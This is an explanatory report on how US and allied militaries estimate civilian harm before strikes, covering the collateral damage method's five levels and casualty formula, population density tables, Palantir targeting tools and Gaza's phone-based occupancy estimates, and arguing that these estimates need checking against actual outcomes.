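# Validating AI Estimates of Civilian Risk in Military Targeting and Strike Approval

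## What a civilian risk estimate is and how it enters a strike decision

A civilian risk estimate is a forecast of the harm a planned military attack may do to civilians. In the US military, the formal version is the collateral damage estimate, which covers the people and buildings near a target. For some strikes, it includes a casualty estimate, the number of civilians the strike may kill or injure. A commander considers the collateral damage estimate alongside intelligence and legal advice when deciding whether to strike, and if so, when and how. Trained analysts have produced these forecasts for years with reference tables and fairly simple software, and AI systems now supply parts of them.

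A collateral damage estimate assumes that planners have identified the target correctly. If they mistake an isolated family home for a command post, the estimate may be zero and the strike may still kill everyone in the house. Even a very good estimate does not protect against this error, which is called misidentification.

### A planned strike, from nomination to the check afterwards

The United States has released a good deal about its targeting procedure, and NATO's is similar. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine for choosing and attacking targets, divides the work into six phases, from the commander's objectives to an assessment of results. In a set of teaching slides, Van Hoofstat (2018) illustrates the phases with the example of a headquarters whose forces threaten civilians in Tripoli.

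First, someone proposes the headquarters as a target. An analyst opens an electronic folder on it and collects the intelligence, the legal points and the reasons to think an attack would serve the commander's objectives. Intelligence agencies may then vet the target, which means checking whether the site does what the folder claims. The Joint Chiefs of Staff intend vetting for targets that analysts could easily mischaracterize or that may have both civilian and military uses. They advise against vetting every target because that would draw analysts away from the risky cases. Next, a board checks the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when forces may fire. The headquarters goes on a target list only after this check. Hospitals, schools, religious sites and other protected places go on a separate no-strike list.

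Planners now match a weapon to the target, and analysts estimate what else the weapon would damage. Their method has five levels of increasing detail. They stop at the first level that shows a low risk, and only the fifth produces a casualty estimate. The analysis of the headquarters in the slides reached the fifth level. The headquarters' entry gives two figures, 250 and 12, apparently the casualty estimates for day and night, and the slide restricts the attack to night. So the estimate changed the plan before anyone had to approve or refuse it.

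The file sent for approval contains the target data, the weapon options, the collateral damage estimate for each option and the odds that the attacking force gets through. A military lawyer advises on the law and the rules of engagement. The commander then approves, rejects or changes the target list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that nobody should make the decision "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". Their earlier instruction, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which a later edition has replaced, also required analysts to tell the commander about the assumptions and uncertainties behind any measures they had counted on to reduce the harm.

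People move, so an estimate may be wrong within days, even after the strike has been approved. The 2015 instruction describes estimates as "perishable." The unit that carries out the attack therefore confirms the target again, and it must call off the attack if the place is no longer a lawful target.

After the strike, staff carry out a combat assessment to determine whether the strike damaged the target, whether the weapons worked, whether to strike again, and what collateral damage occurred. The doctrine lists the pre-strike estimate among the inputs to this phase and an assessment of actual collateral damage among its outputs, so on paper the same staff have both the forecast and the result.

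### A strike decided in minutes

In urgent strikes, all of this happens in less time. In its doctrine, the US military calls this dynamic targeting and uses it for targets that turn up during current operations, usually within the current 24-hour period. The steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Staff make the collateral damage estimate in the "target" step, when they also check the target's legality, choose the weapon, make sure friendly forces are clear and obtain the decision. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete nearly the whole sequence by itself, with much less outside coordination.

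The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general intelligence standards to urgent strikes as to others, but concede that analysts may know urgent targets in less detail. They also allow commanders to accept more risk to civilians when delay is dangerous, for instance when an enemy is about to use weapons of mass destruction. The estimation method does not limit troops firing in self-defense.

Planned strikes leave detailed records, while urgent strikes leave few records and perhaps no formal estimate. A test of the estimates that uses only complete records would probably miss the strikes in which analysts had the least time to get the number right.

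### The three legal duties

The law of war gives the estimate its purpose, through three duties.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at military targets and never at civilians or civilian objects. In an update to its law of war manual, the Department of Defense describes a duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets. The collateral damage estimate helps only a little with this judgment, because it starts from the assumption that the target is military. But the surveillance done for the estimate can reveal a mistake, for example by showing children coming and going from a supposed barracks.

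Precautions are the steps that attackers must take to verify targets and reduce harm. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to "do everything feasible" to verify what they are attacking. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, explains that "feasible" usually means practicable, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. If staff spend longer on each review, for example, they review fewer targets, and a military may weigh that. Wolf argues that the duty to verify nevertheless covers every stage at which a civilian could be wrongly listed as a target, including the choice of features that software uses to sort people into targets and non-targets. An estimate helps planners meet the duty to reduce harm because it lets them compare options. If it is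 250 civilians by day and 12 after dark, for example, planners have a reason to wait until dark.

Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The law gives no formula for weighing the two, so a commander has to judge whether the harm would be excessive. The casualty estimate informs the commander's assessment of civilian harm, but not of military advantage.

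Both sides of that comparison are forecasts. The rule refers to "expected" harm and "anticipated" advantage because commanders must decide before they know the result. If the law went by results, its judgment of a commander would depend on luck, however careful or reckless the decision had been. The US manual likewise refers to good-faith assessments of the information available at the time.

On March 17, 2017, a US strike in west Mosul targeted two snipers on the second floor of a building. According to the Pentagon, the strike also set off explosives that the Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. The trade publication Defense Daily reported in 2021, from documents released under the Freedom of Information Act, that the general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for the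 previous two days. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused the strike if he had known.

So a commander can act lawfully on a badly wrong estimate, and the proportionality rule protects civilians only about as well as the forecasts behind it. Good faith presumably has limits, though, because once a military learns that its estimates tend to be too low, that knowledge is part of the information available for the next strike.

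### The cutoff value

For years, US forces also used the casualty estimate to decide who could approve a strike. If the estimate exceeded a threshold called the non-combatant casualty cutoff value (NCV), the commander had to refer the decision to a higher authority. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2015 definition, those strikes went to the Secretary of Defense or the President for review, unless the rules of engagement delegated that power to someone lower. The Secretary or the President normally set the NCV for each operation, and regional commanders could set their own if neither had.

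Suppose the cutoff for the Tripoli headquarters had been 20 expected civilian deaths. The local commander could have decided on a night attack, with an estimate of 12, but a day attack, with an estimate of 250, would have needed a decision from a higher commander. The cutoff doesn't determine whether an attack is legal. Twelve deaths could be excessive for a minor target, and a strike well above the cutoff could be lawful if the expected military advantage were great enough.

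In Defense Daily, Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who ran a drone operations cell in 2001, traced the civilian casualty cutoff to the first night of the war in Afghanistan. A drone crew had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer objected that the four people around him might be civilians, and Omar drove away. Some months later, US Central Command held a conference to set acceptable numbers in advance, so that a commander facing the same objection could cite one. By this account, the cutoff was first meant to permit strikes at least as much as to restrain them. The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It was zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration, until the rules loosened at the end of 2016.

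In 2018 the Pentagon dropped the cutoff value, a fixed number of people, from its doctrine as a standard part of the estimation method. A spokesman said of these values that officials "did not find them to be either effective or useful". Under the joint doctrine of September 2018, a target still goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President when the expected collateral damage exceeds the regional command's criteria for sensitive targets.

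People who want the cutoff back see it as a way to prompt discussion of how much harm is acceptable. Sarah Holewinski, then Washington director of Human Rights Watch, called it the "forcing mechanism" for that conversation. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, argued that air forces are too far removed from the people below to do without such a check, and that lower cutoffs are associated with less civilian harm. That association is plausible but hard to interpret, because commanders set cutoffs to suit the target. Gersten mentions a cutoff of 30 for a strike on Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a strike on a low-level commander. Some of the difference in harm may therefore come from the type of target and campaign.

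Opponents say that a fixed cutoff replaces judgment. Gersten thinks no fixed figure can allow for the confusion and speed of war. David Deptula, a retired general who helped to plan the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, objected that a cutoff of zero goes far beyond what the law requires and gives an enemy like the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Gersten also recalled asking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, for authority to exceed the cutoff, once by waking him in the night. Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". This could mean that the calls added nothing but delay, or that officers called only about strikes they were sure they could defend, having already dropped weaker ones because of the cutoff.

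Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting official who was advising the Dutch peace organization PAX, raised the more basic objection that a threshold serves little purpose if nobody can trust the estimate it is applied to. This seems right, and it applies to any numerical trigger. If the estimate is 12 but should have been 30, the commander is misinformed, and under a cutoff of 20 the decision also stays with the wrong person.

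### Decision-support software, and what it means to validate an estimate

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes. According to Wolf, such a system may, for example, propose targets, calculate the collateral damage expected from an attack, or suggest a course of action. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. This distinction holds only if the person really decides, which is doubtful if reviewers have only seconds or habitually accept the system's output.

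*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Palantir's Maven Smart System supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Maven combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. "Supported" could mean many things, and the figure does not show how often software estimated the risk to civilians.

Someone should check the accuracy of these estimates, whether they come from an analyst or a model. Validating estimates means comparing them with what happened over enough strikes to tell error from luck. One strike proves little, because an estimate of 12 deaths may have been reasonable even if nobody died. The word "validation" causes confusion because in US targeting doctrine it usually means the board's check that a target fits the law and the commander's orders.

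The test for stated risks is calibration, which means that events given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. If 200 strikes each have a stated 5% chance of harming at least one civilian, we would expect about ten to harm someone. If 40 do, the stated risk was too low by a factor of about four, even if the analysts worked carefully.

The 2015 instruction includes many checks on procedure. Analysts must qualify and obtain certification, auditors inspect the training programs, and a technical group accredits the tools. These checks help ensure that two analysts with the same facts reach the same number, but both can still be wrong if the facts are bad. Garlasco recalled that targeting staff in 2003 relied on old census figures for Iraq. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned against treating the method's values as "ground truth". They also called its results conservative, which can be tested by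 checking whether actual harm over many strikes comes in below the estimates.

Analysts can also use outcomes to judge a whole campaign. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early US military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which rose. This finding bears on whether the technology delivered what its supporters promise, but it doesn't show whether the estimate for any particular strike was accurate. Even if every estimate is correct, harm can rise because a force strikes more often or accepts more risk.

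The Pentagon has resisted gathering statistics on its estimation tools. Its spokesman told Defense Daily that the process is rigorous and that the department routinely updates it with analysis of weapons and strikes. He said that isolating one tool's effectiveness in reducing civilian casualties is generally not practical because so many things affect casualties. Larry Lewis of the research group CNA, who helped write a 2010 civilian casualty study for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed. He called such statistics practical and necessary, given the differences he and others had seen between predicted and actual harm.

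The spokesman and Garlasco were partly talking about different things. The spokesman is right that it is hard to show that a tool reduces casualties, because that requires knowing what would have happened without it. Showing that its predictions are accurate requires two numbers for each strike, the harm predicted and the harm that occurred. For a planned strike, the prediction should already be in the file. Someone has to investigate to find out what harm occurred, and Garlasco said that the US military had stopped investigating on the ground in 2015. He had done such work for the United Nations in places that were hostile to investigators, and saw no reason why the Pentagon could not.

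## How the formal collateral damage estimate is calculated

In the US method, analysts estimate civilian harm by combining the size of nearby buildings, a reference table of how many people such buildings usually hold, and a rough factor for how many of those people the weapon would hurt. Anyone comparing this estimate with the actual harm needs to know that analysts count the people there only if someone has been watching the place.

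The steps below come from CJCSI 3160.01B, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in December 2015 and the government later released. The version in force is CJCSI 3160.01E, dated July 31, 2024. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026), for the course that qualifies US analysts, cites the 2024 version and still covers the same five levels and a casualty worksheet. The general method is therefore probably the same, but specific values and rules may have changed, so anyone validating a recent estimate needs the current text.

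### Five questions and five levels

The method comes down to five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected places or environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilians will the attack probably kill or injure?
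5. Would that harm be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does the decision have to go to a higher commander?

For the first question, analysts only confirm that someone else has identified the target, and they stop if nobody has. The Joint Chiefs of Staff add in a footnote that, according to feedback from operations, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification. If so, most incidents, though not necessarily most deaths, would come from an error the calculation doesn't account for.

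For the second and third questions, analysts draw a hazard area around the target, where the risk to civilians exceeds a set threshold, and look for civilians and civilian objects inside it. If they find none, the result is "low" and they can usually stop. If they find any, the result is "high" and they move to the next level, where a more specific analysis usually gives a smaller area.

| Level | What the analyst considers | "Low" | "High" |
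|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory | Nothing civilian in the hazard area | Go to level 2 |
| 2 | Guided weapons as a group | Nothing civilian in the hazard area | Go to level 3 |
| 3 | One particular warhead | Nothing civilian in the hazard area | Go to level 4, or in some cases straight to 5 |
| 4 | One particular warhead and the construction of nearby buildings | Nothing civilian in the hazard area | Go to level 5 |
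| 5 | The number of civilian casualties | At or below the cutoff value for at least one time of day | Above the cutoff value at every time of day, so a higher authority decides |

Some targets always go to level 5, including dual-use targets, which serve both civilians and the military, and targets where the enemy is holding human shields. A strike also goes to level 5 if it could release toxic chemicals or floodwater and planners cannot avoid the risk. At a dual-use target, analysts count everyone inside as a civilian unless they have more specific intelligence.

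A low result still allows some risk. For the first three levels, the edge of the hazard area is where an unprotected person standing in the open has a 10% chance of a serious wound. If 20 people stood just outside that edge, this definition would allow almost two serious wounds on average. The real risk should be smaller, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff round the distances up. A low result from levels 1 to 4 usually contains no casualty number, so a validator has to score it as a statement about risk.

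At level 4, slight blast damage to buildings replaces wounds as the threshold, on the assumption that civilians are indoors and that walls protect them from fragments. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say the method assumes this because nobody can accurately predict where passers-by will be. They also concede that the method doesn't characterize debris thrown by a blast, which forces have observed in operations to be a significant hazard to civilians. A validator with limited time might start with the strikes that analysts rated low at level 4, since those ratings depend most on people being inside.

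Most of the higher levels also add restrictions on how the attacker may carry out the strike, and a low result holds only if the crew follows them. When a strike causes unexpected harm, a validator has to check whether the crew followed the restrictions before concluding that the estimate was wrong.

In urgent strikes, a ground controller, an artillery observer or the aircrew may make a "field" estimate, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded mode that can increase risk. They want someone in the approval chain to be a certified analyst, and say staff should document the estimate for later review.

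### The casualty formula

At level 5, the analyst fills in a worksheet with one line for each affected building or outdoor area. The calculation for each line is:

> Casualty estimate = floor area × fraction affected × (people per 1,000 square feet ÷ 1,000) × casualty factor

Floor area is length times width times the number of floors. The fraction affected is the share of the building inside the hazard area, rounded to the nearest 5%. The number of people per 1,000 square feet comes from the population density table for that country or region, which gives separate figures for day, night and special events. The casualty factor is the share of those people the strike would kill or injure.

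Suppose an apartment house near a target measures 60 by 50 feet and has two floors, or 6,000 square feet in total. Half of it lies in the hazard area, so the affected area is 3,000 square feet. If the table lists 4 people per 1,000 square feet at night, there should be 12 people in that half. With a casualty factor of 0.25, the estimate is 3 casualties.

The casualty factor is either 1.0 or 0.25. Analysts use 1.0 for people outdoors, people inside a dual-use target, and people in any building that extends into the inner half of the hazard area. They use 0.25 for people in buildings that only the outer half touches. If one corner of the apartment house crossed into the inner half, the factor for the whole affected area would become 1.0 and the estimate would rise from 3 to 12. Actual injury rates presumably change more gradually with distance, so the formula probably overestimates casualties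 for some buildings and underestimates them for others, even when the number of occupants is right.

The analyst adds up the lines, adds any known human shields and any casualties that specialist agencies expect from chemical releases or flooding, and rounds the total up to a whole person. The total counts deaths and injuries together, so a validator who compared an estimate of 3 with a count of deaths alone would make the method look more cautious than it is.

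Analysts also make choices that change the total. They leave out buildings they judge to be shielded from the weapon's effects, for instance by another building in between. When nearby buildings differ in strength, they may base the analysis on the nearest one, on the weakest one, or on each separately, and using the weakest can produce a higher casualty estimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept all three approaches but ask analysts to be consistent and to record their assumptions in the target folder. Reviewers need that record to reproduce the estimate later and to trace any errors in it.

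The estimate requires little computing. In the Joint Targeting School's five-day course, students take a practical exam that lasts 90 minutes with an electronic worksheet or 105 minutes with a calculator. They must score at least 80% on both this exam and a written one. The one-hour lesson on automated estimation software comes after the exams and is not required for qualification, so an analyst can qualify without passing any test on the software.

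### If three times as many people live there

Now suppose fighting has driven families out of the next district, and relatives in the apartment house have taken them in. The building holds 72 people, or 12 per 1,000 square feet, instead of the 24 people the table implies. With everything else unchanged, the casualty estimate should be 9. But the building looks the same from above, so an analyst who relies on a satellite image and the table will still estimate 3.

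Under the 2015 rules, this could change who decides. With a cutoff value of 5, the local commander could approve the strike on an estimate of 3, but an estimate of 9 would send the decision to a higher authority. Even without a cutoff value, an estimate that is too low could change who decides if it keeps a strike below a regional command's threshold for sensitive targets.

Restricting the time of the attack may not help either. If the estimate is over the cutoff at night but not during the day, the analyst can rate the strike low and restrict it to daytime. This works if people go out during the day. Oak Ridge National Laboratory produces the density tables. For countries without recent census or survey data, it estimates how many people are home during the day by leaving out those at work or school. When schools have closed and people have lost their jobs, that daytime figure will be too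 low.

Analysts may replace the table's figure with a better one from current intelligence, such as pattern of life data or a ground commander's assessment. A presence estimate from an AI system could enter the formula at this step. The Joint Chiefs of Staff treat the refined estimate as valid only while forces maintain the pattern of life data and the identification of the target. Analysts can make this correction only if someone is watching and notices that the usual figure no longer applies.

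Under the instruction, analysts who can't establish the pattern of life around tents fall back on the density for a poor family's house in a village or the countryside. That density may suit a herder's tent, but it could be far too low for a crowded camp of displaced people.

### Where the density figures come from

The regional commands tell Oak Ridge, a US Department of Energy laboratory in Tennessee, which tables they need first. The form in the 2015 instruction lists just under 30 types of place, including apartment buildings, schools, warehouses and stadiums. The released copy has no figures, so outsiders can check the arithmetic but not the densities analysts used at the time.

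*Uncertainty Quantification Techniques for Population Density Estimates Derived from Sparse Open Source Data* (2013) describes the figures as estimates, drawn largely from open sources, for human activities "under normal patterns of life". The project then covered more than 250 countries and summarized its data with simple statistics such as the range and mean. The paper proposed a way to turn experts' answers to plain questions into a starting probability distribution, which data could refine. Oak Ridge has since adopted this approach, known as Bayesian updating. Each new observation of a real building shifts the distribution and usually narrows it.

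Occupancy per 1,000 square feet is rarely reported for individual buildings, so researchers at Oak Ridge estimate it from other data. For example, a hypothetical museum that opens ten hours every day and has 365,000 visitors a year averages 1,000 visitors a day. If each stays two hours, about 200 are inside at any moment while it is open. With 50 staff and 100,000 square feet of floor, that comes to 2.5 people per 1,000 square feet. If the researchers don't know how long visits last, they use a distribution from similar places, which makes the result less certain.

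For homes, the population density is the average household size divided by the average dwelling size. In the apartment house example, that is four people per 1,000 square feet. *Waffle Homes*, a paper on estimating room sizes from aerial images of unfinished buildings, reports that the necessary records exist for most of Europe, North America and large parts of Asia but are harder to get elsewhere. They are probably harder to get in many of the places where the United States has carried out strikes in recent years, such as Somalia.

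Cultural differences in how people use space are another source of error. *What the People are Within, the Buildings Express Without* (2018), an Oak Ridge conference abstract, calls this variation the project's greatest challenge and acknowledges that the researchers are guided by their own cultural perceptions and biases. Until then, they had measured only the area of the buildings themselves, which could give the wrong density for a school where classes also meet in a courtyard or under an awning.

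ORNL's *Human Geography*, the laboratory's current overview of this work, describes the tables as probability estimates. For hospitals in the Philippines, ORNL put the daytime median at 3.39 to 3.81 people per 1,000 square feet. This range is narrow because it describes uncertainty about the median, and any one hospital may be much emptier or fuller. For schools in Tokyo, the median was about 1 and the 90th percentile apparently about 15.

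If the building in the example were such a school, a density of 1 would give an estimate of 0.75, which rounds up to 1. A density of 15 would give 11.25, which rounds up to 12. Both densities come from the same distribution for one type of building in one city. The worksheet allows only one density for each time of day, so the commander sees a 1 or a 12 and not the range.

A validator should therefore ask which point on the distribution analysts used. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that the densities are based on "standard maximum population densities", which suggests a figure toward the high end. If so, the estimates should exceed actual occupancy most of the time in peacetime, and may leave some room for error in wartime. If a command enters medians, about half the buildings will hold more people than estimated, even before anyone flees there.

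Oak Ridge checked its population densities in a small, mostly residential district of Tokyo by multiplying them by the buildings' floor area and comparing the totals with the official register. The district's 1,414 registered residents fell between the 10th and 50th percentiles of the estimates. This is reassuring for homes in a peaceful city with excellent records, but shops and offices were harder to check because no one had an exact count of visitors. Oak Ridge also had no fixed rule for giving older data less weight, and in a war a two-year-old figure may no longer match the population.

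A related Oak Ridge project, described in *LandScan mosaic enables high-resolution gridded population estimates with explicit uncertainty* (Adams, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025), has tried to carry the uncertainty through to the final number. It started from the laboratory's detailed population maps, which treat a building as residential if its use is unknown and assume one or two floors if its height is unknown. Adams and colleagues warn that such estimates can create "a false sense of certainty". Their method draws each building's use, floor count and occupancy rate at random from probability distributions, computes the population, and repeats this many times to get a range.

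The technique was applied to flood risk in a Philippine city, and it would also suit the casualty formula. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, their errors multiply too. If the apartment house had four floors instead of two and three times the expected density, the estimate should be 18, not 3. With the technique, a commander could get a likely casualty count and the probability of exceeding the cutoff. Probabilities would also be much easier to calibrate against real strikes, which the Pentagon has so far resisted doing even for its single-number estimates.

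### What the method leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that the method excludes several things, including people whose presence can't be predicted with reasonable certainty, such as someone walking down the street or driving past. At level 5, analysts must include predictable crowds, such as those in rush-hour traffic or at a soccer game. Whether people's presence is predictable depends on the available intelligence, so a force with little surveillance can leave out more people without breaking the rules.

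The estimate also excludes weapon malfunctions, unknown delivery errors and any changes an operator makes to the delivery tactics. It assumes that weapons and their guidance work as designed, but it does account for the ordinary scatter in where working weapons land.

The estimate also excludes secondary explosions, such as a hidden weapons cache going off, because nobody can consistently predict them. By the Pentagon's account, the 2017 strike in west Mosul shows how much harm the estimate can miss as a result. Under the instruction, commanders should keep the added risk in mind, but they get no number for it.

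The requirement for a formal estimate doesn't cover tank cannons, machine guns, or many of the guns and rockets that aircraft fire directly at a target. The tables assume rolling terrain and soft soil, but weapon effects can reach significantly farther on flat, open ground.

These exclusions are reasonable, but they make the calculation harder to judge. Validators can leave out strikes in which a weapon failed or a cache exploded when they are testing whether the formula works. They have to include those strikes when testing how well the estimate informed the commander, because the civilians were just as much at risk. If a military reports only the first test, its estimates will seem to have protected civilians better than they did.

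The Joint Chiefs of Staff write in the instruction that casualty analysis "is not an exact science" and that there is no precise means of predicting the civilian population near a target. They say that analysts must never portray the result as a precise "casualty count". Yet the worksheet ends in a whole number with no range, which a commander could easily mistake for a count.

The rule on old images has a similar weakness. If analysts can't base the estimate on imagery less than 90 days old, they may still produce it, and the commander may still approve the strike, but they must present the additional risk to the commander. An 80-day-old image requires no such warning, although a neighborhood can empty or fill within a few days of fighting. Even a recent image mostly shows buildings and usually won't show a change in the number of people inside.

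### The French version

France's joint center for military doctrine (CICDE) published its own doctrine, *Collateral Damage Estimation*, in 2014. *Collateral Damage Estimation* also has five levels and describes itself as "totally interoperable" with the US and NATO method. France's national targeting center is among the allied schools that use the Joint Targeting School's course material. French and American analysts may therefore have learned the same assumptions, so their agreement is weak evidence that an estimate is right.

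The French text also warns that its estimates "cannot accurately quantify real damages" and leave out civilians who appear unexpectedly. It says the person who authorizes a level 5 strike must understand that the strike will cause collateral damage, whereas in the American method a strike can reach level 5 and still receive a low rating.

For levels 1 to 4, CICDE promises a constant level of risk. National military leaders set that level for each theater, for example at 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Given enough strikes and good investigations afterwards, a validator could test fairly directly whether the actual risk matches the level set.

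The approval rules differ too. In France each level corresponds to a rank of decision-maker, so approval depends on how far the analysis had to go. Under the 2015 US rules, the casualty estimate at level 5 determined whether the decision went higher. In the apartment house example, the building is inside the hazard area whether it holds 24 people or 72, and the French rule would send the strike to the level 5 authority in both cases. That person might still see a casualty estimate of 3 when it should be 9, but an error in the density table would not change who makes the decision.

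## Identifying what the AI system estimates and from what data

Before checking whether an AI estimate of civilian risk is right, a validator has to find out what it measures. If a screen shows "civilians: 0" beside a house on a target list, the zero might mean that image-recognition software found nobody in the latest drone video. It might also mean that no school or clinic on a stored list is near the house, or that a formula based on phone signals gave an estimate below 0.5, which the software rounded down. All three could be correct even if a family is asleep inside the house.

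One way to identify what the system estimates is to rewrite each output as a claim that could be false, with a place, a time and a unit, such as "Four people were in this house at 9 p.m." An output like "Civilian presence: low" can't be rewritten this way until somebody defines "low" and says which area and hours it covers.

Military software now supplies, or could supply, six main kinds of output:

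| Quantity | Usual input | Output | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a building is used for | No-strike lists, maps, older intelligence | A label, such as "school" | The label stays the same after the use changes |
| Whether anyone is there | Drone video, phone signals | Yes, no or a probability | People hidden from the sensor count as absent |
| How many people | Census figures, phone counts, density tables | A number | One building gets the average for its area |
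| Whether they are civilians | Phone records, contacts, behavior | A label or score | Ordinary wartime behavior looks suspicious |
| Whether the scene has changed | Older and newer images | An alert, or no alert | Changes indoors go unnoticed |
| What the reports say | Intelligence reports, messages, field notes | A written summary | The summary invents or omits a fact |

An error in one row can cause an error in the next. If software labels an apartment building as a warehouse, an analyst will look up the population density for warehouses, and the casualty estimate will probably be too low even if the rest of the calculation is right.

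### What a building is used for

Palantir, the company behind Maven, has a tool called Collateral Concern Check for finding civilian sites near a proposed target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes it as a search of stored data within a certain distance of the target. The search always includes the no-strike list. The user chooses the distance, any other data sets and how often to run the check.

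An empty result therefore means the chosen data contain no civilian site within the chosen distance. A clinic that opened in someone's front room last month probably won't be on any list, and a school just outside the search area won't appear however good the data are. To test the tool, a validator needs the distance used in each search, the data sets searched and their dates.

The no-strike list can be out of date, so Palantir suggests adding newer sources, such as phone locations and photographs from aid groups. Palantir's product sheet *Target Workbench* (2023) also advertises warnings about the age of intelligence. Such a warning helps if it uses the date when someone last observed the site, but a ten-year-old label can look new if the warning uses the date when someone last edited the entry.

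Outdated data may have contributed to the strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, during the 2026 US campaign. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* attributes the strike to a data set that still listed the site as military, although the school had been separate from the military facility since at least 2016. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) states that no public account attributes the strike to an AI error, and cites reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If those reports are right, a better on-screen warning would not have been enough to prevent the strike.

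### Why "none detected" is not "none present"

Palantir's Target Workbench, an application for managing targets, can also use AI to detect civilians, including people passing through an area. Users confirm or reject the detections and can then include them in the Collateral Concern Check. If the software detects two people on a roof and a hurried user rejects the detection, the final screen may look the same as if the software had missed them. A validator therefore needs the original detections and the user's decisions as well as the final result.

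Software can also miss people whom no sensor could have detected. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a study for the research group CNA, notes that civilians may be inside buildings or vehicles where military forces don't observe them. It mentions confirmed cases of families hiding in buildings in areas of heavy fighting.

How much an empty look tells a commander depends on two numbers: the chance that the house was occupied before anyone looked, and the chance that a look detects the people in an occupied house. Take 1,000 similar houses, 400 of them occupied, so that the prior chance is 40%. Suppose a drone detects the occupants of an occupied house 60% of the time and never reports people in an empty one. It finds people in 240 houses and nothing in the other 760. Of those 760, 600 are empty and 160 are occupied. After one empty look, the chance that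 someone is in the house is:

> (0.4 × 0.4) ÷ (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6) = 0.16 ÷ 0.76 = 21%

If each pass has an independent 60% chance of detecting the people in an occupied house, the number of missed houses falls from 160 after the first pass to 64 after the second and about 26 after the third. The chance that a house with nothing detected is occupied is then 26 in 626, or 4%. But if the drone missed the families because they stay under a roof, it will miss them again on the next two passes, and the chance will still be 160 in 760, or 21%. A log entry of "three passes, nobody seen" could describe either case, so the validator has to know what blocked the view.

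The prior chance of occupancy also matters. If displaced families have filled the district and 80% of the houses are occupied, seeing no one in one look at a house still leaves a 62% chance that people are inside.

An analyst should not enter zero occupants in the casualty formula because an observation detected nobody. If houses still have a 21% chance of being occupied after such an observation, and each occupied house holds ten people, the average is about two people per house. Any one house would contain either nobody or ten people, so a commander would need both the probability of occupancy and the likely number of people if the house is occupied.

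The 60% in this example is invented. For a real system, someone has to measure the chance of detecting people indoors, at the relevant time of day and with the same sensor. The early Maven tests cited by Just Security measured how well the software recognized tanks, which is a different task.

### How many people: phone signals in Gaza

The best-documented method for estimating the number of people in a building comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In the New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, Kingsley (2024) reports that intelligence officers routinely used a simple model based on phone activity. Seventeen soldiers and officials described its use.

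The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them the size of a few city blocks. It estimated the number of working phones in each from the signals that reached cell towers. It then compared phone and Wi-Fi use with prewar levels to estimate the share of residents who remained. Officers typically assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its neighborhood, so in effect they calculated:

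> People in the building = prewar residents × share of the sector's residents who remain

Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, a legal analysis of the method, explains that if, for example, half the residents of a sector have left, the estimate for a building that used to house ten people is five.

The method assumes that a fall in phone use means people have left. The Washington Post's *Israel touts civilian warning system, but for Gazans, nowhere is safe* (2023) describes a control room where staff directed evacuations with a color-coded map of the population. Up to 75% of residents had left the green zones, and the blue zones held up to three times their normal population. On the evening of the day the article describes, a near-total communications blackout hit Gaza. Limited service returned the next day, but few people had electricity to charge their phones. If software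 treats an outage as a fall in phone use, it will count people as having left when they are only out of contact. A validator should check whether the software records outages as missing data.

Phones are also an uneven sample of people. Gaza had about 1.04 million active mobile subscriptions before the war, according to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024), for a population of more than 2 million. Young children presumably had few of them. The method can allow for this as long as the number of people per phone stays the same. But if families with two phones each start switching one off to save power, the estimate falls by half although nobody has left. The signals can also put a phone in the wrong sector.

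Crowding can make the figures for individual buildings badly wrong even when the sector's total is right. Suppose ten houses had ten residents each and half of the 100 residents have left. The method estimates five people in each house. If the remaining 50 have moved into the two strongest houses, 25 in each, the other eight are empty. The average error over the ten houses is zero, but a strike on an occupied house would endanger five times as many people as estimated.

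Kingsley describes a similar case, an Israeli strike on November 16, 2023, that hit a three-story building on the edge of Gaza City. The military said it was trying to destroy a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived in the building before the war. Two surviving brothers said 52 people were inside during the strike, and they counted at least 42 dead. Kingsley concludes that the method would have indicated only a handful of civilians, because much of the neighborhood had left.

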